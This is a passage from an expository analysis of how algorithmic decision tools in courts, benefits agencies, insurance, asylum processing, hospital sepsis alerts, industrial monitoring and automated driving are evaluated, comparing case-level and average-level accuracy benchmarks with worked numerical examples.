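The objection shows that a judge can't avoid statistical reasoning by ignoring the score, but judges can still add something. The better judges in Angelova and colleagues' study improved on an algorithm by using facts it lacked, and a judge can let a defendant challenge those facts. A hearing can establish, for example, that a missed court date was due to a hospital stay. As in the taxi case, this is a reason to gather more evidence about the person, but not to ignore the statistics.

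The right to an individual sentence, like Cen and Raghavan's right to be an exception, concerns how judges decide, not how often they are right. A court can protect this right by requiring judges to consider facts outside the score and to give reasons that the defendant can challenge. To choose a tool, the court still needs average results, with needless detention and missed offences reported separately. It could also ask judges to record a provisional decision before they see the score. This would identify the defendants whose treatment changed because of the score, so that a second judge could review the reasons while those detained were still in jail. It wouldn't show how detained people would have behaved if released.

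## Administrative and insurance review

Eligibility for a benefit or for insurance coverage of an operation usually depends on facts that already exist, such as last month's earnings or the state of a patient's hip. A later reviewer can often establish those facts, but nobody can find out how a jailed defendant would have behaved if released. Agencies and insurers can therefore check more of their decisions than criminal courts can, though they often learn of an error only when somebody complains.

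### Procedures designed for the typical case

In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the US Supreme Court considered how careful an agency has to be before it stops someone's disability benefits. George Eldridge had received benefits for anxiety and back strain. Officials read his medical reports and his answers to a questionnaire, concluded that he could work again, and stopped the payments. He could have a hearing afterwards and receive the missed payments if he won, but he argued that the Constitution entitled him to a hearing before the payments stopped.

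The Court ruled against him after weighing three things: what he stood to lose, how likely the existing procedure was to go wrong and how much an earlier hearing would help, and what earlier hearings would cost the public. It thought written medical reports were usually reliable, so an earlier hearing would correct few errors. It had required earlier hearings for welfare recipients, partly because they might have nothing to live on while they waited and their cases more often depended on whether a witness was believable. The Court wrote that the risk of error should be judged across "the generality of cases, not the rare exceptions".

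This test resembles a comparison of average losses that includes the cost of each procedure. Using it means accepting that any affordable procedure will wrongly end some people's benefits. Justice Brennan's dissent described harm to one family that back pay a year later would not undo. The Eldridges had lost their home and furniture after their benefits ended, and all of them were sleeping in one bed.

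Under the ruling, the average case determines how much procedure everyone gets, but officials must still consider each person's own case within that procedure. The agency had to tell Eldridge why it meant to stop his benefits, show his representative the evidence and let him answer it.

An agency could also apply the Court's test group by group. Suppose it stops benefits for 10,000 people, 300 of them wrongly. Of the 10,000, 500 have an illness that makes it hard to complete forms, and this group accounts for 200 of the 300 errors. If hearings correct half of all errors, holding them for everyone would prevent 150 errors, or one for every 67 hearings. Holding them only for the 500 would prevent 100, or one for every five. An agency that considered only the typical claimant would reject universal hearings without considering the cheaper option of hearings for the 500 alone.

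### Rules about the individual patient

In utilization review, health insurers decide whether the treatment a doctor has requested is medically necessary. The California Legislature's *SB-1120 Health care coverage* (2024) regulates insurers that use AI for this. The software must consider the patient's medical history and circumstances, and it may not base its conclusion "solely on a group dataset". It may not deny, delay or modify care by itself. Only a doctor or another qualified health professional may refuse a request as medically unnecessary, after considering the patient's records and the requesting doctor's recommendation. In a California State Senate statement, supporters of the bill argued that an algorithm does not have full information about a patient's history and needs.

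Medicare Advantage, the part of the US Medicare programme that private insurers run, has a similar rule. According to the AAMC, which represents US medical schools, a memo from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency in charge of Medicare, says insurers may use algorithms to help with coverage decisions, but not algorithms that rely on a larger data set instead of the patient's own record. The law firm Norton Rose Fulbright explains that insurers may use software to predict how long a patient will need care after a hospital stay, but can't end coverage just because the predicted time is up. Someone must first assess the patient's condition.

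Even when a prediction is accurate on average, an insurer that uses it to decide when to stop paying can cut off patients who still need care. Suppose 100 patients with the same injury need 20 days of nursing care on average, but 40 of them need 10 days, 20 need 20 days and 40 need 30 days. A prediction of 20 days for everyone is correct on average, but if the insurer stops paying on day 20, 40 patients lose coverage for the 10 more days they each need. An examination on day 20 would identify them.

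Like the right to an individual sentence, these rules govern how people decide, not how often they are right. Doctors, like judges, cannot avoid group data altogether, and the word "solely" in the Californian law allows for this. The law also requires insurers to review the software's performance periodically to make it as accurate as possible. It therefore combines attention to the individual with a check on average results.

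Another, much stricter clause requires that the software not "directly or indirectly cause harm to the enrollee". Taken literally, this means avoiding harm in every case, which is impossible for software that influences uncertain decisions. A regulator could more realistically treat the clause as a reason to investigate each serious harm, alongside a limit on how often harm occurs.

Patil and Graham (2025) report in *The Trump Administration's First Regulatory Action on Medicare Advantage* that CMS left out a proposed ban on discrimination by insurers that use AI when it completed its rules in April 2025. The ban would have protected groups of patients, which a requirement to consider each record separately may not do. An insurer could cite the patient's own history in every denial and still deny patients with one disability far more often than others.

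### The mixture in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act sets special duties for uses of AI that it classes as high-risk. These include triaging emergency patients, helping public authorities decide who gets essential benefits and services, helping officials examine asylum claims, and helping judges research and interpret facts and law and apply the law to a case. A 2026 amendment postponed the duties for these uses to 2 December 2027 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026).

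The Act draws on both standards:

- **Accuracy.** The provider must declare how accurate the system is and how it measured this.
- **Groups.** Where appropriate, the provider must also describe how well the system performs for the particular groups it will be used on.
- **Override.** The people who oversee the system must be able to disregard or reverse its output in any particular situation.
- **Explanation.** Someone whom a decision significantly affects can ask what part the system played in it and what the main reasons were.

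The Act doesn't require the person and the system together to beat either benchmark. A benefits office could buy a system with a declared accuracy of 95%, give its staff an override button and comply with these duties even if its staff reversed good recommendations as often as bad ones. To find out whether they did, the office would need the reliance patterns for a sample of cases, as in the clinical studies.

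Software that only prepares material for an official may also be exempt from the duties, provided it doesn't profile people. A summary can still change the official's decision by leaving something out.

### Averaged income in Australia

An Australian scheme popularly called Robodebt ran from 2015 to 2019 and claimed money back from people on benefits. Benefit payments depended on what a person earned in each fortnight, but the tax office had only the total an employer had paid over a longer period, often a year. If the benefit and tax records didn't match and the person supplied no further evidence, the system divided the total evenly across the fortnights and treated the result as actual income.

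Suppose a fruit picker earns $1,600 a fortnight for half the year and nothing for the other half. A simplified benefit pays $600 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar earned above $200. She claims only when she has no work.

| | 13 fortnights with work | 13 fortnights without work |
|---|---|---|
| Actual income per fortnight | $1,600 | $0 |
| Averaged income per fortnight | $800 | $800 |
| Benefit she received | $0 | $600 |
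| Benefit due on her actual income | $0 | $600 |
| Benefit due on averaged income | No claim | $300 |
| Supposed overpayment | None | $300 |

The system would claim $300 for each of 13 fortnights, a total of $3,900, from someone who owes nothing, even though its figure for her yearly income is exactly right. The method works for people who earn the same amount every fortnight, but they are less likely to need benefits for part of the year. People tend to claim benefits in the fortnights when they earn least, so averaging usually overstates their income in those fortnights and creates false debts far more often than it hides real ones.

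In 2019, the government conceded in a case brought by Deanna Amato that averaged income alone could not prove a debt. When the Federal Court of Australia approved a settlement in 2021, it said the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people.

A case-level comparison would have exposed the problem quickly. The agency already had a second income figure for each fortnight, the one the person had reported, and it could have checked payslips or asked the employer which figure was right. It mostly left that work to the person accused. An average-level test could also have caught the problem if officials had checked a random sample of debts against payslips. But a test of only total income or money recovered would have made the scheme look accurate or profitable. Checking casual and seasonal workers separately would have shown where the errors were concentrated.

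### Fraud findings in Michigan

In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency introduced MiDAS, a system that compared claimants' reports with employers' reports and could treat a mismatch as a sign of fraud. It then sent the claimant a questionnaire, often through an online account that people no longer checked once their benefits had ended. If the claimant didn't reply in time, the system could make a finding of fraud with no official involved. The claimant then had to repay the benefits, plus a penalty of up to four times that amount, and the state could take the money from wages and tax refunds.

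Charette (2018), in *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System*, gives the results of the agency's later review:

| How the agency found fraud | Findings | Share that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| System alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| With some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% |

About 44,000 of the 62,784 findings were therefore wrong. The agency would have been right far more often if it had cleared everyone the system alone had judged fraudulent. MiDAS's average error rate was high enough to condemn it without a case-level benchmark, and a review of 100 random findings in the first month would almost certainly have shown this.

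The officials may have handled different kinds of case, so the lower error rate with human involvement doesn't prove that they halved the errors. Nearly half of the findings with human involvement were still wrong, so involving an official didn't ensure accuracy.

Often no person made a final decision from the output of Robodebt, or of MiDAS in its automatic cases, so neither was decision support in the strict sense. Robodebt's averaging also used no machine learning. Both schemes failed because nobody checked enough of the results against the facts before sending demands for money. A more careful choice between benchmarks would not have made up for that.

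### Summaries of asylum interviews

The UK Home Office has tested AI at an earlier stage, before an official forms a view. Its *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) covers two tools based on language models, neither of which recommends a decision. One summarises asylum interview transcripts, which can exceed 50 pages. The other searches and summarises official information about conditions in the asylum seeker's country.

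Officials with interview summaries spent 23 minutes (32%) less per case reviewing transcripts, which implies a fall from about 72 minutes to 49. The search tool saved 37 minutes per case. Specialists checked every interview summary first and removed 9% as inaccurate or incomplete. At these rates, summaries for 1,000 cases would save officials about 380 hours, and 90 of the summaries would be faulty.

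The Home Office also compared a sample of decisions made with and without the summary tool, and found a similar share to be sound. This comparison doesn't show that faulty summaries are harmless, because specialists had already removed the ones they found. If officials worked without that check and each faulty summary had a one-in-three chance of causing a wrong decision, there would be about three more wrong decisions per 100 cases. The officials logged 334 cases with the tool and 95 without, which is too few to detect such a change. Even if reviewers had examined every case and found about 10% unsound in each group, the margin of error on the difference would have been about seven percentage points either way.

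The time saving has a similar weakness because it doesn't account for the specialists' work. If checking a summary against the transcript takes more than 23 minutes, checking every summary would take the Home Office more time than the summaries save. The summaries didn't show where in the transcript each statement came from, so officials couldn't easily check them. In the first survey, about six of the 26 officials who replied (23%) lacked full confidence in the summaries.

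In *Asylum*, a minister's written answer to Parliament, Norris (2026) stressed that officials cannot use the summary tool to decide a claim. None of the officials the Home Office interviewed thought the tool had influenced their decisions. But people may not notice when an omission from a summary influences them. If a claimant mentions a threat once on page 38 and the summary leaves it out, an official who skims the transcript may never consider it. EIN, an immigration law information service, reports a legal opinion that makes a similar point. Both tools write new text for the official to consider, rather than just organising existing documents.

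Researchers could run a better test by giving the same interviews to two groups of officials, one with only the full transcript and one with the transcript and an unchecked summary. They could then compare the decisions case by case and trace each difference to a particular omission or error. Some of the summaries should contain known faults, so that they can measure how many the officials notice. The average time saved would still matter, because a shorter queue helps everyone waiting, but the Home Office could weigh it against a measured number of wrong decisions.

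### When people review only the denials

In 2025, CMS announced WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction), a six-year trial to begin in January 2026 in six US states. It covers selected treatments in traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself. Technology companies use AI to help decide whether a requested treatment meets Medicare's rules, but a licensed clinician must make any recommendation not to pay. The companies earn a share of the spending they prevent, which gives them a financial reason to refuse requests. The clinician's review is meant to protect patients from this incentive.

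Suppose that 800 of 1,000 requests are medically necessary and that the software would deny 180 requests, including 40 necessary ones. Clinicians review those 180 and approve 30 of the 40 necessary requests, but they also mistakenly approve 10 of the 140 unnecessary ones.

| | Software alone | Clinicians review denials |
|---|---|---|
| Necessary care denied | 40 | 10 |
| Unnecessary care approved | 60 | 70 |
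| Total errors | 100 | 80 |

The review protects patients from being wrongly refused care by examining each proposed refusal individually. Nobody reviews the 820 requests that the software approved, so the 60 unnecessary treatments among them go ahead. Some may be operations that do more harm than good. SB 1120 has the same asymmetry, since it requires a clinician's judgement to refuse care but lets others at the insurer approve it.

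An insurer can defend this arrangement if a wrongful denial is much worse than a wrongful approval, or if the patient's own doctor has already considered the risks of treatment. But the insurer shouldn't describe the arrangement as a safeguard against all the software's errors. It could have clinicians review a random sample of approvals to estimate how many are wrongful.

The protection also depends on clinicians actually reviewing the denials, which a legal requirement to sign them does not ensure. If they confirmed 95% of the denials without reading the records and reversed the rest roughly at random, they would correctly approve 2 of the 40 necessary requests but mistakenly approve 7 of the 140 unnecessary ones, raising total errors from 100 to 105. ProPublica, a US news organisation, reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 payment requests in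 two months after software had flagged them, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That is too little time to read a medical record, though Cigna disputed the report's account of its process.

A low reversal rate may mean that reviewers merely confirm the software's decisions, or that the software is right nearly every time. Insurers could find out by giving reviewers some old cases in which the denial is known to be wrong and counting how many they catch. They could also have a second clinician decide a sample of requests without seeing the software's answer, then compare the decisions, allowing for the usual disagreement between clinicians.

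### Appeals

A right of appeal can partly make up for inaccurate decisions. The agency doesn't have to predict which decisions are wrong, because people who know their own circumstances come forward to contest them. Someone billed for a debt they don't owe can produce payslips that the system never had.

However, the success rate of appeals is a poor guide to the error rate of the original decisions. In *Mathews*, the two sides cited reversal rates ranging from 58.6% of certain appealed decisions to 3.3% of all decisions. The Court was cautious about both figures because people could submit new evidence on appeal, and 30% to 40% of appealed cases involved a new medical examination. A reversed decision may therefore have been reasonable on the evidence available at the time, in which case it would not count as a mistake under the attainable benchmark.

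KFF, a US health policy research organisation, reported in *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 50 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2023* (2025) that patients or their doctors appealed 11.7% of denied requests, and that insurers wholly or partly reversed 81.7% of those denials. Out of 1,000 denials, about 117 led to an appeal and 96 to a reversal. If every reversal corrected an error and every failed appeal was rightly refused, the share of wrong denials could be anything from about 10% to 98%, depending on how many of the 883 unappealed denials were wrong. The true figure is probably well below the top of that range, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal, but the appeals data can't show how far below.

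Appeals also help fewer patients than the 81.7% might imply. If 100 people receive wrongful denials, 12 appeal and 10 win, the other 90 go without the care or pay for it themselves. Halving wrongful denials would help 50 people, including those too ill or discouraged to appeal. People who appeal may also wait a long time. Eldridge faced a delay of more than a year, and EIN reported in 2025 that British asylum appeals took nearly 50 weeks on average.

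Asylum seekers also can't challenge an error in a summary if they don't know the summary exists. According to SOAS's *The use of AI in the UK asylum system*, the Home Office doesn't tell applicants when it uses the tools in their cases. It could send each applicant the summary and ask for corrections before making a decision. Similarly, Michigan's agency could have confirmed that claimants had received its questionnaire before treating silence as guilt. To find errors in the cases of people who still don't respond, agencies can have an independent reviewer check a random sample of unappealed refusals. If many of those refusals are wrong, the agency should reopen similar cases instead of waiting for each person to complain.

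## Safety-critical monitoring

An agency decides a case when somebody applies, but monitoring requires constant decisions about whether to raise an alarm, and the right decision is nearly always not to. Hospitals monitor patients who may get worse, chemical plants monitor pressure and temperature, and automated cars monitor the road. A company that deploys an AI system may also run a second program that checks it for signs of failure. Ferrario is referring to this last kind of monitoring when he calls the case-level benchmark useful for "safety-critical model monitoring", but the same arithmetic applies to all of them.

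### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a dangerous event happens in one of every 1,000 hours. A monitor detects 90% of these events and raises a false alarm in 1% of the hours without one. In 100,000 hours, there are 100 events. The monitor detects 90 of them and raises 999 false alarms, so only about one alarm in twelve is real.

If every error counted equally, this monitor would look worse than one that never sounded an alarm, because it is wrong in 1,009 hours and the silent one would be wrong in only 100. The monitor is worth having if a missed event is more than about 11 times as bad as a false alarm, which is easily true of a gas leak.

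The operator can choose a different balance by moving the cut-off, as these invented settings show:

| Cut-off | Events detected (of 100) | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 99 | 4,995 | 2% |
| Medium | 90 | 999 | 8% |
| High | 70 | 100 | 41% |

Lowering the cut-off from high to medium adds about 45 false alarms for each extra event detected, and lowering it from medium to low adds about 444.

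The best setting also depends on how staff respond to alarms. Nurses might act on 95% of alarms at the high cut-off but only 70% at the medium one, because most alarms at the medium cut-off are false. They would then act on about 67 real events at the high cut-off and 63 at the medium one, so the more sensitive setting would lead to fewer responses to real events. A hospital therefore has to measure how often staff act in time, as well as how often the alarm sounds.

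A false-alarm rate also means little unless the manufacturer states how often the monitor makes a prediction. A monitor that made one prediction a minute, each with a 1% chance of a false alarm, would raise at least one false alarm in about 45% of hours if the errors were independent.

### A sepsis alert in US hospitals

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, each hour's delay in treatment is associated with a 4% increase in mortality. Epic Systems, which makes patient-record software, released a sepsis alert in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

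Researchers at the University of Michigan then tested the alert on 38,455 hospital stays. Habib (2021) reports that it detected only 33% of sepsis cases, and that only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. It scored a patient with sepsis higher than a patient without it 63% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. The study, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, describes this performance as substantially worse than Epic had reported.

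Part of the gap came from how Epic defined sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers explains that Epic used billing codes, which he considers imprecise and not clinically meaningful. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the alert was also less accurate in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses.

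Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which hospitals can tune on their own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested both versions on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems. The new version ranked a patient with sepsis above a patient without it 82% to 92% of the time, depending on the health system, compared with 65% to 84% for the old version.

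To compare the four health systems, the researchers chose a cut-off in each that would detect 60% of sepsis cases.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-off score (out of 100) | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out of the test | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |
| Share of all sepsis cases detected | 42% | 51% | 54% | 48% |

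If Michigan had copied Emory's cut-off, it would have detected fewer than 60% of the cases in the test. The third row shows patients who developed sepsis within an hour of arriving, before a blood count was available. The software can't score such patients reliably, so the researchers left them out. The last row, calculated from the others, counts them as undetected. Some were probably so ill that doctors recognised sepsis immediately, but the alert will still detect fewer than 60% of a hospital's sepsis cases.

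Wong and colleagues note that three other systems, COMPOSER, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System and Sepsis Watch, have generally scored higher in published studies. But all such systems give frequent false alarms. Staff using Epic's new version would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that began within the next 12 hours.

### One patient or hundreds of predictions

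The Epic software produces a new score every 15 minutes, so a single patient may have hundreds. In a case-level comparison, evaluators have to decide whether to count each patient or each prediction as a case, and the choice can greatly change the result.

In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) evaluated the new version of the sepsis model at both the patient level and the prediction level, using 31,951 hospital stays near Boston. The software ran in the background, so its scores could not influence the doctors.

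| | By patient | By prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of ranking a sepsis case higher | 86% | 62% |
| Share of alerts that were right | 14.5% | 4% |
| False alerts for each true one | 6 | 24 |

The comparison by patient used the highest score in the eight hours before sepsis began, or the highest score of the whole stay for patients who never developed it. Nobody on the ward knows when those eight hours start, so this method relies on hindsight. It also leaves out false alarms from earlier in a sepsis patient's stay. The comparison by prediction tested whether the highest score from the past two hours predicted sepsis in the next eight, which is closer to the question a nurse faces when an alert appears.

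The 62% may understate what a hospital could achieve, because Tuttle and colleagues used the version without local tuning. In the four health systems that had tuned it, the comparable figure for a 12-hour period was 75% to 85%. A ward needs the patient count if it puts patients on a watch list, and the alert count if it sends a nurse for every alert.

Many hospitals mute the alert for some hours after it sounds. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated muting it for eight hours, the software's score for ranking patients fell to 53%, little better than chance. A false alarm at 2 p.m. would silence the alert until 10 p.m., even if the patient developed sepsis at 9 p.m. Muting therefore reduces interruptions partly by hiding correct alerts.

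None of these figures measures whether doctors with the alert do better than doctors without it. An alert adds nothing if the doctor is already treating the patient. Wong and colleagues therefore also measured how early the new version's correct alerts came, compared with the first sign of a doctor's suspicion, such as an order for antibiotics. The typical lead was between 1.4 and 7.1 hours, which could be enough to help, but they did not study whether fewer patients died.

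The ground truth also depends on doctors' decisions. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if someone had ordered a laboratory culture and antibiotics. If doctors dismissed a correct alert and never treated the infection, the alert would count as a false alarm. To find such cases, a hospital would need specialists to review a sample of dismissed alerts.

### Protective devices in plants

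Some protective devices, such as a valve that shuts off a reactor when the pressure gets too high, may go unused for years. Engineers often judge such a device by its average probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that it won't work when it is needed.

Suppose the valve develops a hidden fault about once every 50 years, and technicians test it once a year and repair any fault they find. A fault then stays hidden for half a year on average, so the valve is out of order about 1% of the time. If the pressure becomes dangerous once every ten years, it will do so while the valve is out of order about once every 1,000 years on average.

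Because there is only one valve, an average is the natural standard here, and the case-level benchmark would add nothing. But the risk varies over time: the chance that the valve is faulty is close to zero just after a test and almost 2% just before the next one. If technicians test the valve every spring and dangerous pressure occurs mostly in late winter, the real risk is nearly twice the average. Testing in late autumn instead would reduce that risk at no extra cost.

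Engineers can't confirm such a low failure rate by waiting for emergencies. By the rule of three, showing a rate below 1% would take about 300 emergencies without a failure, and this plant has one a decade. They therefore have to rely on deliberate tests and on records from similar valves elsewhere.

### Automated driving, on average and scenario by scenario

Rules for automated vehicles use both case-level and average-level standards. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* covers fully automated vehicles, such as driverless shuttles, and defines unreasonable risk as an "overall level of risk" higher than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. This is close to an average-level standard, with human driving as the baseline.

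An overall safety level can hide a transfer of risk from one group to another. Suppose that human drivers on certain routes seriously injure 90 people in cars and 10 cyclists a year, and that automated vehicles would seriously injure 50 people in cars and 20 cyclists. Total serious injuries would fall from 100 to 70, but twice as many cyclists would be hurt. The European Commission also requires manufacturers to show that the system is free of unreasonable risk in the relevant traffic scenarios, including rare and dangerous ones. If those scenarios include cyclists, the assessment could reveal the increased risk to them.

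*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) focuses more on single scenarios. It covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways and similar roads without continuous input from the driver. Such a system must not cause any collision that is "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". For conditions the rules don't specify, the original 2021 text, reproduced by Lexploria, required the system to minimise risks at least as well as "a competent and careful human driver" could.

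Regulators need to know which collisions are preventable. *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* describes two mathematical models that the regulation provides for three types of motorway event. The models separate scenarios in which the system must avoid a crash from those in which it can only make the crash less severe.

A simplified example with invented figures shows how such a model works. Another car cuts in front, travelling 10 metres per second more slowly. A careful driver takes one second to react, during which the gap shrinks by 10 metres, and then brakes at 5 metres per second squared. The gap shrinks by another 10 metres before the speeds match, so the driver can avoid a crash if the initial gap is more than 20 metres. An automated system that reacts in 0.2 seconds and brakes equally hard can avoid one if the initial gap is more than 12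 metres.

Suppose a test includes 100 cut-ins at 15 metres and 100 at 25 metres, and the automated system doesn't always recognise the vehicle cutting in.

| Crashes | Careful driver | Automated system |
|---|---|---|
| 100 cut-ins at 15 metres | 100 | 30 |
| 100 cut-ins at 25 metres | 0 | 5 |
| Total | 100 | 35 |

On average the system is far safer than the driver, but it fails the scenario standard because of the five crashes at 25 metres, which a careful driver would have avoided. In the terms used for medical decisions, these crashes are counterfactual harm. If both kinds of cut-in are equally common on real roads, refusing to approve the system would prevent those five crashes but allow 70 others. The strict standard is easier to defend if the manufacturer can correct the fault before the cars go on sale, since the public then gets the benefit without the harm.

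Regulation 157 gives Ferrario's claim some support, because it shows that engineers don't consider a good average sufficient for safety-critical work. But its standard differs from his case-level benchmark, because it compares the system with a model driver whose abilities are fixed before the test. Nobody gets credit for a lucky guess. (One sentence in the regulation goes further and says that any collision the system can safely avoid, it must avoid. Taken literally, this would also apply to the cut-ins at 15 metres.)

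The regulation also covers unanswered alarms. When the system can't continue, it signals the driver to take over, and if the driver doesn't respond, the car performs a manoeuvre designed to minimise risk. A hospital could similarly pass an unanswered sepsis alert to a second clinician, but with 24 false alerts for each true one, it would first have to make the alerts more accurate.

In June 2026, a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. UN News (2026) reports that the system must drive at least as well as a competent human, and that manufacturers must keep monitoring how it performs on real roads. An official quoted in The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* expects the rules to take effect in January 2027. According to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs, the drafts relied less on strict pass-or-fail tests than on manufacturers'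 safety management, documented safety case and monitoring after launch.

To "match or exceed" a careful driver could mean doing so on average or in every scenario. Monitoring after launch can measure the average, but it can't show directly what a careful driver would have done in a given crash. To find that out, investigators would have to reconstruct the crash from the car's stored data and run a model of a careful driver on the reconstruction.

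### Several monitors on one stream

An operator who worries about missed events can add a second monitor and respond if either one sounds. As with a nurse and software in triage, this rule matches the case-level benchmark for real events but produces more false alarms.

The size of the benefits and drawbacks for the operator depends on whether the monitors make the same mistakes. In the next table, as before, each monitor detects 90% of events and raises false alarms in 1% of the hours without an event. In the rows with shared errors, half of each monitor's misses and half of its false alarms occur at the same time as the other's.

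| Rule, over 100,000 hours | Events missed (of 100) | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor | 10 | 999 | 8% |
| Either sounds, unrelated errors | 1 | 1,988 | 5% |
| Either sounds, shared errors | 5 | 1,499 | 6% |
| Both sound, unrelated errors | 19 | 10 | 89% |
| Both sound, shared errors | 15 | 500 | 15% |

With unrelated errors, the second monitor reduces missed events from ten to one and roughly doubles false alarms, but with shared errors, five events still go undetected. More monitors of the same kind may not help with those five. If a blocked sensor feeds every monitor, none will detect the event, but each will still add some false alarms. A plant would do better to add a monitor that measures something else, such as temperature instead of pressure.

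The case-level benchmark doesn't determine which rule the operator should use. If the two alarms' errors are unrelated, choosing the better prediction for each hour would leave 1 missed event and about 10 false alarms. If all errors count equally, waiting for both alarms comes closest to this benchmark, with 29 errors, 19 of them missed events, compared with 1,989 errors for responding to either alarm. Responding to either alarm is better only if a missed event is more than about 110 times as bad as a false alarm. The average-level benchmark gives the same ranking. An operator who cares mainly about missed events has to give them more weight in the loss or set a separate limit on them.

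Suppose a missed event is 200 times as bad as a false alarm. Responding to either alarm then gives a total loss of 2,188, compared with 2,999 for one monitor, so it easily passes the average-level test. The case-level benchmark is 210, but hardly any of the gap between 2,188 and 210 comes from bad decisions. When only one monitor sounds, there is a real event less than 1% of the time, and no one can tell from the alarms alone when that is. The attainable benchmark for someone who knows only whether each alarm has sounded is therefore 2,188.

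The operator can do better by having a technician check a gauge or a camera before shutting down when only one monitor sounds. When both sound, the event is almost certainly real, and the plant can shut down immediately. If the check takes a minute and reliably reveals a real event, the plant detects 99 events out of 100 and avoids nearly 2,000 needless shutdowns. Waiting for the check would be dangerous if the event does its damage within seconds.

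### When one monitor and an average rate are enough

A single monitor judged on its average rates is enough if no second prediction is available, the events cause similar harm, and the misses are not concentrated on particular people, places or times. The operator also needs enough events, or realistic tests, to measure the rates.

Average-level evaluation is also suitable for detecting gradual changes in a deployed classifier, because these are changes in an average. Suppose a hospital expects its mammography software to flag 6% of women, but it flags 11.3%, as Kelly and colleagues' software did at one London service. Among the first 500 women, the hospital would expect about 30 flags, and chance alone would usually keep the number between 20 and 40. The software would instead flag about 56. Counting flags would therefore reveal the problem within 500 scans, years before the hospital knew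 which women had cancer.

But the overall flag rate won't reveal errors that cancel out. If the software began to flag too many women scanned on one machine and too few on another, the rate might stay at 6%. The hospital should track each machine's rate separately and have a radiologist examine some of the unflagged scans from any machine whose rate suddenly falls.
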